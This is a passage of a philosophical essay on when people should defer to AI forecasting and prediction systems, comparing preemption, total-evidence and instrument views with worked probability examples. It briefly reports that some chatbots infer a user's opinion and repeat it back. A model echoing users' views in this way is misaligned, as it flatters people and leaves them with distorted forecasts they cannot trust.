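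You and the system disagree on 255 + 105 = 360 of the 1,000 questions (36%), and the system is right on 255 of these (about 71%). You give the same answer on the other 640, so your total number of correct answers depends only on whom you follow on the 360.

| What you do when you disagree | Disagreements you get right | Total right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the system | 255 | 850 (85%) |
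| Toss a coin | 180 | 775 (77.5%) |
| Always trust yourself | 105 | 700 (70%) |

If you follow the system in nine disagreements out of ten and choose the exceptions at random, you get 835 right, which is still fewer than if you follow it every time.

The result doesn't depend much on the errors being independent. If you and the system tend to be wrong about the same things, you will disagree less often, but the system will still give 150 more correct answers than you. However much the errors overlap, the system is right in at least two-thirds of the disagreements.

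The second premise matters far more. Suppose you override the system in 60 of the 360 disagreements. If you have no insight into which 60 to choose, you will be right in about 29% of them, as in disagreements generally, and your total of correct answers will fall from 850 to about 825. But if you can pick 60 cases in which you are right 40 times, you gain 40 correct answers and lose 20, so your total rises to 870. Overriding raises your total only if you are right in more than half of the cases you choose. A better record therefore isn't enough to justify preemption, because a person with a worse record might still know when to overrule the system.

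The studies comparing experts with formulas support the first premise more than the second. They mostly tested which method predicted better, not whether an expert who saw the formula's answer could spot its mistakes.

The arithmetic also concerns which answer to give, not how confident to be in it. The system's answer is right 93% of the time when you agree with it (595 out of 640), compared with 71% when you disagree. If you discarded your own view and were 85% confident every time, you would be underconfident when you and the system agreed and overconfident when you disagreed. A defender of the total evidence view can therefore argue that your own judgement should affect your confidence, even when the system's answer is the one to choose.

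Arnon Keren, also a preemptionist, raises another difficulty. An investor must either sell or not sell, but a person deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. In the example, believing the system in every disagreement produces 255 true beliefs and 105 false ones. For someone who thinks one false belief is as bad as three true ones are good, that is worse than having no opinion in any of those cases. Zagzebski replies that an authority can suspend judgement too, and that you will do best by following it when it does. But she accepts that someone who hates falsehood more than they love truth may reasonably withhold belief more often, which makes the third premise false for that person.

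### Which reasons the verdict replaces

In *Preemptive Authority*, the philosopher Grundmann argues that preemption, though it can sound like a demand to stop thinking, is a special case of something ordinary. Suppose some objects look red to you, and a trustworthy colleague tells you that they are under a red light. They still look red, but you can no longer use that as evidence of their colour. Grundmann thinks that laypeople likewise can no longer rely on their own reasons about a subject once they have an expert's judgement on it. The expert has typically considered the layperson's evidence already, and is better at reasoning from it.

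The layperson has to set aside only reasons that belong to the expert's subject. According to Jäger, Grundmann lets a layperson reject a supposed authority because other authorities disagree, because the authority has made a logical mistake, or because the claim implies something false in another field. The loan officer would have to set aside her feeling that the applicant seems reliable, but she could still reject the 12% if she learned that the software had used the file of another customer with the same name.

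A strong feeling that an expert's answer must be wrong isn't enough by itself to reject it. Grundmann gives the example of a rope tied tightly around the equator. If the rope were made 12 metres longer and spaced evenly, people tend to think it would stand almost no distance from the ground, but the gap would be 12 / 2π, or about 1.9 metres. A layperson who rejected every expert judgement that seemed absurd would reject this one too.

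The claim that the expert has already considered your evidence is weaker when applied to software. Loan software uses the inputs its designers chose, which may leave out something the officer knows. Lange warns that a system's general success can lead people to assume its output reflects their own reasons when it doesn't.

Grundmann's distinction also applies to the case of Alexander and his treaty. A preemptionist can accept the kind of reason Alexander stated for keeping his hopes, because it concerned the limits of the agents' record. Developers have tested the agents heavily on questions such as who will win an election, but much less on long-term changes to a whole society. He also notes that AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. But he turned to this reason only after seeing an answer he disliked, as he more or less admits. To avoid this, a person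 would have to decide which questions an agent is good at answering before asking it any.

### Forecasts for decisions that nobody would hire an expert for

Preemption is easiest to defend when a person has little idea of the answer. Jäger says some of its critics accept it when the person is clueless and the source is known to be highly reliable. Most people are in something like this position with most forecasting questions, and until recently they had no practical way to consult a good forecaster.

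In a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander makes a practical case for cheap forecasting agents. An institution that uses human superforecasters has to pay them, wait for their answer, agree with them on exactly what the question means, and then persuade everyone involved that the answer is worth something. Alexander compares the change to the move from hiring a scribe with a clay tablet to pressing a button to publish a post. He imagines companies asking for a forecast before they start a new line of business, defence analysts asking whether a new fighter jet is likely to find a use, and eventually individuals asking how likely a marriage is to end in divorce within five years.

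On this argument, a system only has to predict better than whatever the decision would otherwise rest on, even if the best human forecasters would beat it. The alternative is often one person's guess. When it is, the gap between the system and the user is large, and the user has little chance of picking out the system's mistakes.

Alexander thinks it also helps that an agent is a standard product. Only a few clients can hire a famous forecaster, but everyone can consult the same agent, learn its reputation and know what a colleague means by citing it. A shared source also gives many people a reason to track how well it does. But if the agent has a systematic fault, all its users will make the same mistake at once.

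Alexander also suggests that people will accept a figure like 11% from a machine when they would find it suspiciously precise from a person. This would make good forecasts easier to use, but people would accept a bad system's figures just as readily. He isn't very hopeful that people will listen, because every day he sees intelligent people repeat false claims that an ordinary chatbot would quickly correct, and he expects many to ignore forecasting agents in the same way.

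### When the trusted authority is a bad one

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption can trap people who trust the wrong authorities. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may sincerely judge that the group's leaders are the best guide to the truth. If she then lets their verdicts replace her own reasons, she has no way left to discover that they are wrong.

Jäger, himself a critic of preemption, thinks this objection works only if anyone you believe to be an authority counts as one. On his own definition the belief has to be true, so the leaders are not authorities and nobody has reason to defer to them. But this doesn't help a person inside the group, who cannot tell real authorities from supposed ones. Grundmann's checks may not help her either because, as Jäger points out, the leaders may avoid logical mistakes and there may be no rival authorities for her to hear.

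Lange thinks the problem is worse with AI, because a system can influence what its users see in the first place and gives few of the signs that help people recognise an unreliable expert, such as hesitation or an argument that fails under questioning. A figure of 12% looks the same on the officer's screen whether the software is working well or badly.

A preemptionist would naturally reply that you can monitor the record itself. Preemption replaces your reasons about the question, such as whether this applicant will repay, but leaves in place your reasons for trusting the source. With a prediction system, you can keep checking those against what happens. Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 85% to 70% after the economy changes. Over 100 predictions it would get about 70 right, and a system that was still 85% accurate would almost never do that badly. Over ten predictions the fall would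 be easy to miss, because a system that is 85% accurate gets seven or fewer right about 18% of the time.

This is a good reply where outcomes arrive quickly and everyone can see them, as with storms. It is weaker for loans, because a bank that refuses every applicant above its risk cut-off never finds out which of them would have repaid. A forecast about 2040 has no outcome to check yet.

The first premise is that the system does better than you, so to keep checking it you need a record of your own as well as the system's. People who always defer soon stop producing their own. At the National Hurricane Center, the official forecasts are already no longer independent of the AI model they are compared with. A preemptionist can keep her own record by writing down her answer before she looks at the system's and scoring both later, though this takes some of the time that deferring was meant to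 save. Zagzebski's view allows this practice, because replacing your reasons doesn't require you to ignore them.

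## The view that a prediction is one piece of evidence

Defenders of the total evidence view think you should combine a system's prediction with whatever else you know, though they accept that a good system's prediction may be the strongest reason you have. They disagree with preemptionists, who say you can keep your own reasons as long as you don't use them to decide what to believe.

### Advisors instead of authorities

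Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, compares an expert to a witness at a trial. The prosecution and the defence often call experts who disagree, and the jurors have to base their verdict on all the evidence. If an expert's word replaced the jurors' other reasons, a jury would have little to do. Lackey concludes that people should always treat experts as advisors and weigh their testimony with the other evidence.

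Preemptionists answer with the track-record argument, that anyone who sometimes departs from a better source will do worse than the source. Zagzebski supports it with experiments in which subjects predict whether a light will flash green or red. It flashes green 75% of the time. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green for about 75% of the flashes, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

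Lackey replies that people could match the rats without discarding any reasons, if they always gave the authority's word more weight than all their other reasons combined. They could do even better by following the authority except when what it says is highly doubtful, which they can judge only by comparing it with their background knowledge. So in Lackey's view, a preemptionist who refuses a doctor's order to take 4,000 pills is already weighing evidence.

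That policy does better only if people's doubts are usually right. Lackey also suggests departing from an authority only when you know it is wrong. This rule can't lower your score, but it is hard to follow because being confidently wrong feels much like knowing.

Jäger makes the simpler point that authorities are not omniscient. He retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight that crossed one point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without giving a reason. Bocheński followed him. Jäger thinks Bocheński probably had good reasons that the instructor had not considered. The instructor may still have been right, but Bocheński could not find out whether his own reasons would have made a difference.

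Your own reasons can also matter when you and the authority agree. Jäger reports an argument by the philosopher Katherine Dormandy that an authority's belief plus your own independent reason can make a claim more probable than the authority's belief does alone. Preemptionists object that the authority has often considered your reason already, so you would be counting it twice. Jäger answers that you gain new information when you learn that an expert finds your reason convincing. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much more confident you should be.

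### The broken leg

Meehl gave the standard example of a fact that should override a formula's prediction. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg. You should expect him to stay at home, however good the formula's record is. Its designers were not wrong to leave out broken legs, which are too rare to include.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) gives a general rule for such cases. Suppose you trust a weather forecaster's judgement completely, and she puts the chance of rain at 5%, but she doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds. Your probability should be the one she would give if she knew about the seeding, so you should neither adopt her 5% nor ignore it.

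When you can't ask the forecaster, you can estimate the answer using odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier your fact is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't.

For example, a forecasting agent estimates a 10% chance that a factory in your town will close this year. A friend who works there tells you that the managers have stopped ordering raw materials. Suppose this is nine times as likely at a factory that is about to close as at one that isn't. The old odds are 0.1 / 0.9, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by nine gives 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

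Counting cases shows why this works. Imagine 1,000 factories that each have a 10% chance of closing, so 100 close and 900 stay open. Orders have stopped at 90 of the 100 that close (90%) and at 90 of the 900 that don't (10%). That makes 180 factories where orders have stopped, and half of them close.

The same calculation applies to the broken leg. If the formula gave the man a 90% chance of going out, the odds were 9 to 1. If a newly broken leg is 100 times as likely on a night when he stays at home as on a night when he goes out, the odds fall to 9 to 100, a probability of about 8%.

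### Counting a fact twice

The calculation counts your fact twice if the system has already used it. Suppose the local newspaper reported that the factory had stopped ordering, and the agent read the article. Without the article, the agent's forecast would have been about 1%. The article raised it to 10%, and you have now raised it to 50% for the same reason. If 10% was the true frequency, your expected Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25.

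Often the system has already used information related to your fact, such as a report of falling sales. Your fact is then still evidence, but weaker evidence. The right likelihood ratio is conditional on everything the system already used.

| What the agent already had | Likelihood ratio | Your new probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the orders | 9 | 50% |
| A report of falling sales | 2 (say) | 18% |
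| The news about the orders | 1 | 10% |

Lackey's earlier paper *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) argues that people should neither always replace their own reasons with an authority's nor always add the two. One good reason not to always add them is that the same reason may be counted twice.

The mistake is hard to rule out when a system is opaque, because you would need to know what information the system had and how much that information affected the prediction. A simple loan formula has a short list of inputs that an officer can check. A forecasting agent may list 212 sources, but the list doesn't show how much each one changed the probability.

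Users can also easily misjudge what an agent has found. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a newsletter piece whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes how Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. An agent may therefore have found a fact that a user thinks is obscure. But the piece adds that agents can't always read web pages that people can, so an agent may also miss something that anyone with a browser could see.

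Lange suggests giving the system your reason and asking for an updated assessment. This applies Elga's rule to a case where you can question the forecaster. You could ask the agent about the factory several times with the fact and several times without it, since its answers vary between runs. If the forecast barely changes, the agent either had the fact already or gives it little weight.

The method can fail. Astral Codex Ten complains that ordinary chatbots sometimes work out a user's opinion from earlier conversations and repeat it, and an agent with the same tendency might give your fact too much weight because you brought it up. Adding an irrelevant fact in the same way would be a useful check, because it shouldn't change the forecast. Loan software with fixed inputs can't take the new fact, so the officer has to work out its effect on the prediction herself.

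### Lange's four conditions

Lange turns the total evidence view into a rule for AI. Under this rule, the output of a recognised authority is a contributory reason, meaning one that you add to your other reasons. You defer to the system by default, but you withhold or reconsider your deference if any of four conditions holds.

1. The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself. A bank may have tested its software on people with monthly salaries and then started using it on farmers, whose income arrives after the harvest.
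2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, as with the AI weather models that keep predicting storms that are too weak.
3. A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees. Hurricane specialists faced this with Isaias, when DeepMind's model and the physical models disagreed.
4. You have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as the broken leg.

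The conditions cover when to stop deferring but not what to believe instead. Sometimes a correction is enough. If a model predicts winds that are 10 knots too low on average, a forecaster can add 10 knots and keep using the model.

Lange's rule is closer to preemption than it first appears. When none of the conditions holds, the user defers, whatever her own view of the question. Grundmann's preemptionist can also reject a supposed authority because other authorities disagree. The clearest difference is the fourth condition. Grundmann expects the expert to have already considered a layperson's evidence, whereas Lange lets the layperson use it if the system plausibly hasn't considered it. That condition is easy to meet, because a person who dislikes a forecast can nearly always think of something the system might have missed.

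### What Lange claims for the view

One of the three advantages Lange claims for this account over preemption is that it protects human skill. A specialist who always defers may lose the ability to notice when a system fails, while one who has to look for the four conditions stays involved. But looking for exceptions exercises only part of the skill. An officer who checks whether an application is unusual does not practise estimating the risk of an ordinary one. Keeping her in practice may also help with future cases without making the answer in the current case more accurate.

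Another advantage of this view is that it supports human control without relying on moral or political values. People usually defend human oversight by appealing to accountability or autonomy. Lange argues that accuracy also requires it, because somebody has to notice when a question is outside the system's domain or when two sources conflict, and then decide what to do. Software can do some of this, for example by flagging an applicant unlike any in its test data. The case for human control is stronger when the person knows something that isn't in any computer's records, like what a friend told her about the factory.

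Lange also thinks the view explains why distrust of AI can be reasonable. A user may refuse to rely on a system with a poor record or undisclosed training data because deference to it isn't justified, not simply out of fear of new technology. Preemptionists can give the same explanation, since they ask people to defer only to a source with a clearly better record.

By Lange's standards, few AI systems in 2025 deserved deference. A system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when one of the conditions applies. Lange thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close. Forecasting agents have since built a good record on benchmarks, but a user can't infer from this which of her own questions they will answer badly.

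### The treaty

Scott Alexander in effect relied on the first condition when he set aside the two agents' forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for his treaty between the United States and China. The treaty would use cryptographic checks on data centres to show whether each side was keeping to the agreed slowdown in AI. He defended setting the forecasts aside by arguing that such a question fell outside the agents' proven range.

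Some evidence supports his view. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analysed 169 people's forecasts from 2022 on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that superforecasters underestimated it more than others did. A good general record therefore doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI.

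But the study doesn't show that agents underestimate the chance of treaties. The AI questions were about things like scores on mathematics and language tests, and the forecasters were people. A treaty depends on what two governments decide, which is closer to the geopolitical questions on which the agents have done well.

Alexander also applied the condition unevenly. His question about halving the rate of colds by 2040 also concerned a long-term change across a whole society, but he didn't set that answer aside. He checked it with a human superforecaster, and he could have asked her about the treaty as well. The two agents' agreement about the treaty is weaker evidence than it looks, because such agents usually run on one of a few leading language models and may make the same mistakes.

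Even if the treaty is outside the agents' proven range, that only makes the 1% less reliable and isn't evidence that the treaty is likely. Alexander would need a reason of his own to put the probability much above 1%, such as knowledge of negotiations that the agents had missed, and he doesn't give one. The first condition justifies treating the figure as rough, but he used it mostly as an excuse to keep the belief he started with.

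He may not have needed an excuse to keep working for the treaty. Someone who thinks that unrestrained AI could be catastrophic can accept that the treaty has a 1% chance and still think it worth pursuing. It is more useful to ask how much the campaign improves that chance. If the campaign raises it from 0.1% to 1%, it may be an excellent use of money, but if the chance would be 1% anyway, the campaign achieves nothing. The agents' two figures are compatible with both possibilities.

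### Why an outcome is likely

The newsletter *Telling the Future* makes a similar complaint about probabilities in general. It argues that decision makers often don't know what to do with the probability of a single outcome. They also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so, and to compare many alternatives. Because an agent can answer one detailed question after another, the author thinks it could make probabilistic forecasting a tool for everyone. The author has an interest in that conclusion through work with Preseen, but the argument about what decision makers need doesn't depend on who sells the forecasts.

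Reasons also matter when you have to explain a prediction to someone else. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She hasn't seen his test results. A reliable colleague reviewed them and told her only the diagnosis. The oncologist may well know that the diagnosis is true, but Lackey argues that she shouldn't assert it as an expert, because she can't answer questions about it. A loan officer who knows only that the software returned 12% is in much the same position when the applicant asks why.

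Jäger adds that a good authority can improve your understanding as well as your beliefs. A teacher usually wants pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than discard those reasons and memorise the answer. A bare probability can't improve understanding in this way, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

An agent's written reasons call for some caution, because a statistical adjustment may have changed the probability after the language models wrote them. The reasons are still useful because you can check them. If an agent gives a probability of 10% and explains that the factory is operating normally, but you know the factory has stopped ordering materials, you have good evidence that the agent missed something.

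### Seeing broken legs everywhere

The main objection to the total evidence view is that people are too quick to treat a case as a broken-leg exception. An officer who likes an applicant will easily find something unusual about his case, and the fourth condition seems to permit her to act on it.

False alarms can cancel out the benefit of the real exceptions. Suppose a system gets 850 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and in 20 of its 150 mistakes the user has a decisive fact that it lacked. If she overrides it in only those 20 cases, the total rises to 870. But suppose she also overrides it in 80 other cases, scattered at random, because she wrongly thinks she has a decisive fact. The system would have been right in about 69 of these and she is right in about 11, so the total falls to around 810. About 27 false alarms are enough to cancel the gain from the 20 real exceptions.

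Defenders of the view can reply that an organisation can write the conditions down and audit how people use them. A bank could require an officer who departs from the software's figure to record her own probability, the condition she is relying on, the fact behind it, and why she thinks the software lacked that fact. Later the bank can compare the officers' Brier scores with the software's on the loans it granted. It might find that officers predict better than the software when they cite a letter from an employer, but worse when they cite an impression from an interview. It could then stop accepting interview impressions as grounds for departing from the figure, while still accepting employers' letters.

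The bank can also check the size of an adjustment. An officer who raises a forecast of default from 10% to 50% is claiming that her fact is nine times as common among borrowers who default as among those who repay, given the information the software already used. If the fact appears often enough in old files, the bank can count how common it was in each group.

A formula is most likely to lack the rarest facts, which are also the hardest to audit. A bank may see only one case like the broken leg in ten years. It can score different kinds of rare facts together, but the combined score may then hide bad exceptions among good ones.

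Some checks can be made before the outcome is known. A person who often says that a question is outside a system's domain should say it about as often when the forecast is welcome as when it isn't. Anyone who keeps a log can compare the two rates within a few months, even if the questions won't resolve until 2040.

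## The view that a prediction system is an instrument and not an authority

Preemptionists and defenders of the total evidence view disagree about how an authority's verdict should affect your own reasons. A third group of philosophers denies that a prediction system is an authority. They think it is more like a thermometer, which people rely on without supposing that it knows anything.

People who accept this comparison need not rely on these systems any less. If a good thermometer reads 39°C, a parent will normally believe her child has a fever even if the child's forehead feels cool. The reading replaces her own evidence, much as a preemptionist would recommend. The instrument view changes only her grounds for relying on the thermometer, which are that thermometers of that kind give correct readings and somebody has checked that they do.

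### The argument from understanding

Some scholars argue that when an AI system is accurate enough, people ought to treat it as an expert and rely on its predictions. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, accept that such systems can be very accurate but deny that this makes them experts. Their argument comes from virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities of the person who has it, and it goes roughly like this:

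1. An expert has to understand her subject and reach her conclusions through intellectual abilities of her own.
2. AI systems don't have this understanding or show these abilities.
3. Therefore no AI system is an expert, however accurate it is.

They think a person and a system can be an expert together. A radiologist who has learned to use diagnostic software well may form a "hybrid" with it, and others may then have reason to defer to the pair. According to the University of Zurich's *New Publication* notice about the paper, an AI system alone can have only a weak kind of authority, and only in some contexts.

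The second premise is open to dispute. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) assumes that current AI systems have no mental states, but notes that some philosophers are more optimistic about them.

Even if both premises are true, someone who only wants the right answer may wonder why understanding matters. The best reply is that understanding helps with cases unlike any in the past. A meteorologist who knows that warm water strengthens hurricanes has some idea what to expect when the sea is warmer than ever before, while a rule fitted to past storms may fail without warning. This reply is a claim about accuracy, so people can test it. If a system predicted unusual storms better than meteorologists did, its lack of understanding would no longer be a reason to prefer their forecasts.

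Kerasidou and Kerasidou make a related argument about medicine. They start from the idea that doctors get their authority from the scientific method behind medical practice, and argue that medical AI uses a different method. This may explain why a hospital shouldn't treat software as another doctor, but it doesn't show that the software's predictions are less likely to be true.

### The comparison with human experts

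In *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon* (2026), the philosopher Boisseau argues against the popular analogy between AI and human experts, and objects to describing AI systems as "making predictions" or "issuing diagnoses". Her objection to this language has some force, since people also say that a clock "tells" the time without believing that it has opinions. But to support a conclusion about deference, the objection needs a further premise, that people should defer only to something that really makes judgements.

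In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. Boisseau could then be right about the verbs, but that would not settle whom or what to believe. Majszak and Sartori also suggest that AI is a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

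Prediction systems also differ from ordinary instruments, which is one reason to take that suggestion seriously. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, points out that a traditional instrument applies a fixed rule, which its designers take from physics and check against known standards. An AI system learns its rule from data, so two systems trained differently may measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. AI systems also do some of the work that scientists used to do, such as deciding which patterns in the data matter. Žliobaitė thinks this makes the distinction between instruments and agents less clear, though she doesn't conclude that the systems have intentions or understanding.

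A forecasting agent is even less like a thermometer, because it chooses what to read and can answer follow-up questions. It is also harder to calibrate. Anyone can put a thermometer in melting ice and see whether it reads zero, but no equivalent test exists for an estimate of the chance of a coup next year.

### The arguments from truthfulness and accountability

*No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) gives two arguments against treating large language models as authorities. Because the arguments are about language models, they apply to forecasting agents built on them but not to a hurricane model.

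Mizrahi uses "bullshit" in the philosophical sense of talk produced without regard to whether it is true. If language models are bullshit machines, Mizrahi argues, they don't deserve the respect people owe to an authority. The philosopher Rico Hauswald, whose work Mizrahi was criticising, replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asking in the title why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines. The question is fair, because a thermometer can be reliable without any regard for truth, and the developers of a forecasting agent can supply that regard themselves by scoring its forecasts against what happens. Mizrahi's worry is stronger for the agent's written reasons, since a good Brier score doesn't show that those reasons are true.

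Mizrahi's second argument has two premises: an epistemic authority must be able to take responsibility for what it says and be held accountable for it, and a language model can do neither. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) reports that most philosophers who have considered the matter accept the second premise.

The first premise is harder to defend. Accountability gives people a reason to take care, and a patient may trust a doctor more because she could lose her licence. But her accountability is then only indirect evidence that she is reliable, and a patient who could see the doctor's full record would need it less. A tide table can still be a good guide to the tides after everyone who made it has died. Mizrahi could reply that a tide table isn't an authority, and he may be right about the word, but sailors should still believe the table.

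### Defining authority by what it does for the user

Hauswald's own account starts from a simpler argument against AI authorities. An authority must know or understand much more than a novice, and knowledge requires beliefs. Language models don't have beliefs, so they can't be authorities. Yet people use these models much as they use human authorities. According to Mizrahi, Hauswald sees three ways to resolve this conflict: deny that the models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority.

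He chooses to change the definition. On his account, you defer to a language model when you treat its output as a strong enough sign of the truth to believe what it suggests. Its outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably related to the truth. This account is functional because it depends on what the source does for its user and not on whether the source has a mind.

An obvious objection is that a thermometer would then count as an authority. Hauswald may accept this, since according to Bell he found that people already defer to some things that are neither human authorities nor AI. But if he does, he and the defenders of the instrument view agree about when to believe an output and disagree mostly about what to call its source.

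Bell thinks redefining terms does little to answer practical questions, such as which of two AI systems to trust when they disagree. He suggests reasoning about a system as if it were a human witness, without claiming that it is one. A user would then ask the same questions she would ask about two doctors, such as which has the better record and whether either has something to gain. The comparison helps only where the system resembles a witness in the relevant way, so she would also have to check whether it does.

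### What opacity takes away

If reliability is what matters, users need some way to establish it, and opacity seems to be an obstacle. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) quotes the standard definition of opacity, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge.

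This definition is demanding, because most people couldn't list every relevant step inside a pocket calculator. If opacity alone made belief unreasonable, people would have to give up many beliefs that nobody doubts.

Koskinen argues that AI is a special problem for science because scientists have to trust one another, and an AI system isn't suitable to trust in that way. Koskinen adds that when the system is opaque, no scientist can properly take responsibility for it. Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that people can trust AI-based science without full transparency.

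Those who demand transparency want to justify an output by showing how the system reached it. LIME, a popular tool, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model that imitates the complicated one on very similar cases. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) gives the example of a system that predicts a patient has flu. LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue against it.

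A doctor could use the explanation to catch a mistake, for example if the patient's sneezing came from a known allergy. But the explanation doesn't show that patients with these symptoms usually have flu. To know that, she would need medical knowledge or a record of past patients. Žliobaitė similarly argues that in scientific measurement, explaining an output may do little to show that it is valid.

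### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism, which Durán has developed since 2013, responds to the problem of opacity. It holds that you are justified in believing an output if a reliable system produced it, even if no one can follow the steps. It adapts process reliabilism, an older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs.

Durán counts a system as reliable if it would usually be right across an appropriate range of cases, so a good past record isn't enough. A model tested only on weak storms might have an excellent record and still fail on strong ones. Durán therefore looks for three types of reliability indicators, which are features of how people build, test and use a system that give grounds for trusting it.

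1. **Technical performance.** This covers such things as error rates, data handling and testing. For example, researchers can compare the course of a disease that a system predicts with the records of earlier patients. Poor testing is a sign of unreliability, as with Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses because of faulty software.
2. **Scientific practice.** This concerns how well a system draws on expert knowledge and accepted theory. BenevolentAI, a system that searches for new uses for drugs, has a built-in map of known relationships between diseases, genes and medicines. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19.
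3. **Social construction of reliability.** Here researchers debate the outputs, try to reproduce them and compare them with what else they know. After the baricitinib result, another scientist warned that the drug might leave some patients open to other viruses. The research team largely accepted this limit, and further laboratory tests supported their main finding.

To show why accuracy isn't enough, Durán uses a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photos, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. This means that if you picked one photo at random from each group, the network would rate the criminal's as more criminal about 95% of the time. Durán reads the score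 more loosely, as meaning that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly.

Wu and Zhang also retrained the network on photos with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests that the network had found a real difference between the two sets of photos, but not that the difference had anything to do with crime. Durán calls this sort of work "just a bunch of data analysis" and objects that whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, none of which the network used.

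The high score would also mean less outside the test. Suppose the network correctly labelled 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, and the police used it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 were criminals. It would flag 95 of the criminals and 495 of the other 9,900 people, so only about 16% of those it flagged would be criminals. About 40% of the people in the original photos were criminals, so a much smaller share of those flagged in the test would have been flagged wrongly.

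Durán thinks transparency would not have helped, because it would justify the network's output by pointing to the functions that produced it. That goes too far, because transparency is a good way to discover that a system is unreliable, even if it can't establish that one is reliable. If an explanation had shown that the network was responding to shirt collars, for example, anyone could have seen that something was wrong.

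### Difficulties for computational reliabilism

Humphreys objects that a few absurd errors can ruin a system's claim to reliability, however rare they are. Suppose one storm model is always wrong by 50 miles. Another is wrong by 40 miles in 99 forecasts out of 100 and by 1,000 miles in the other. The second has the smaller average error, at 49.6 miles, but a forecaster might reasonably prefer the first. Durán (2025) responds in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* by proposing conditions meant to prevent such errors. These conditions make the system safer if they work, but by proposing them Durán concedes that how often a system is right isn't all that matters.

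Durán also admits that he has no general rule for weighing the indicators when they conflict. A system that is reliable in one place may also be unreliable in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. This shows that hospitals there couldn't simply rely on its American record, although the doctors could have been wrong rather than the system.

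Schmidt and Blatt complain instead that the theory pays too little attention to users. They discuss a robot that searches buildings for radioactive material. Its screen might label an object "door, 100%". A new user may conclude that the object is certainly a door, whereas someone who knows the software's limits will be more careful. Both see the same output, but only the more careful user has a reliable way of forming beliefs from it.

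A neural network for predicting the risk from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically accurate. But Durán explains that doctors tend to assume such a system predicts what would happen if every patient received the same care, when the data reflect the different care that patients got. A doctor who sent asthma patients home because of their low scores could be taking away the treatment that kept their risk low.

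Schmidt and Blatt also argue that a system must be right more often to count as reliable when more is at stake. They use a well-known example in which you remember that your bank is open on Saturdays, so you plan to pay in a cheque tomorrow instead of queuing today. If paying it in late would cost you a small fine, people will say you know that the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, they tend to say you don't know and should check. Other philosophers think that higher stakes change only how sure you must be before acting, not what you know. On both views, you should check the opening hours when a mistake would be disastrous.

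### Dividing the work of checking

Few users could do all these checks themselves. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to the robot's software, and a police officer sending it into a suspected bomb laboratory can't assess their work. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that responsible belief usually needs an institutional division of labour, in which independent certifiers test systems and other people rely on the results.

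Certifiers would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the system's main parts, how they interact, the problems its developers expect and how they have addressed them. This requires some of the transparency that computational reliabilism was meant to do without. Certifiers also have to examine users' training. The robot's radiation map, for example, is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, and an officer who doesn't know this might walk into a contaminated laboratory that looks safe on the screen.

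Users who rely on certification have to trust the certifiers. Schmidt and Blatt think people in liberal democracies can usually do so because experts keep checking the certifiers' work and anyone is free to expose misconduct. That is plausible where certifiers are established and independent, but less so where the only organisation able to test a system is the company that sells it. Public benchmarks partly serve as certification for forecasting agents, but they score the agents and not the beliefs users form after reading the answers.

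### Relying on a hurricane model that nobody can explain

Hurricane forecasting is a good test of the instrument view, because forecasters rely on an AI model even though nobody can say why it gets a particular storm right. Computational reliabilism explains their reliance better than a transparency requirement, under which following the model would be unreasonable. Forecasters have measured the model's errors over many storms, and meteorologists publicly compare its forecasts with the results.

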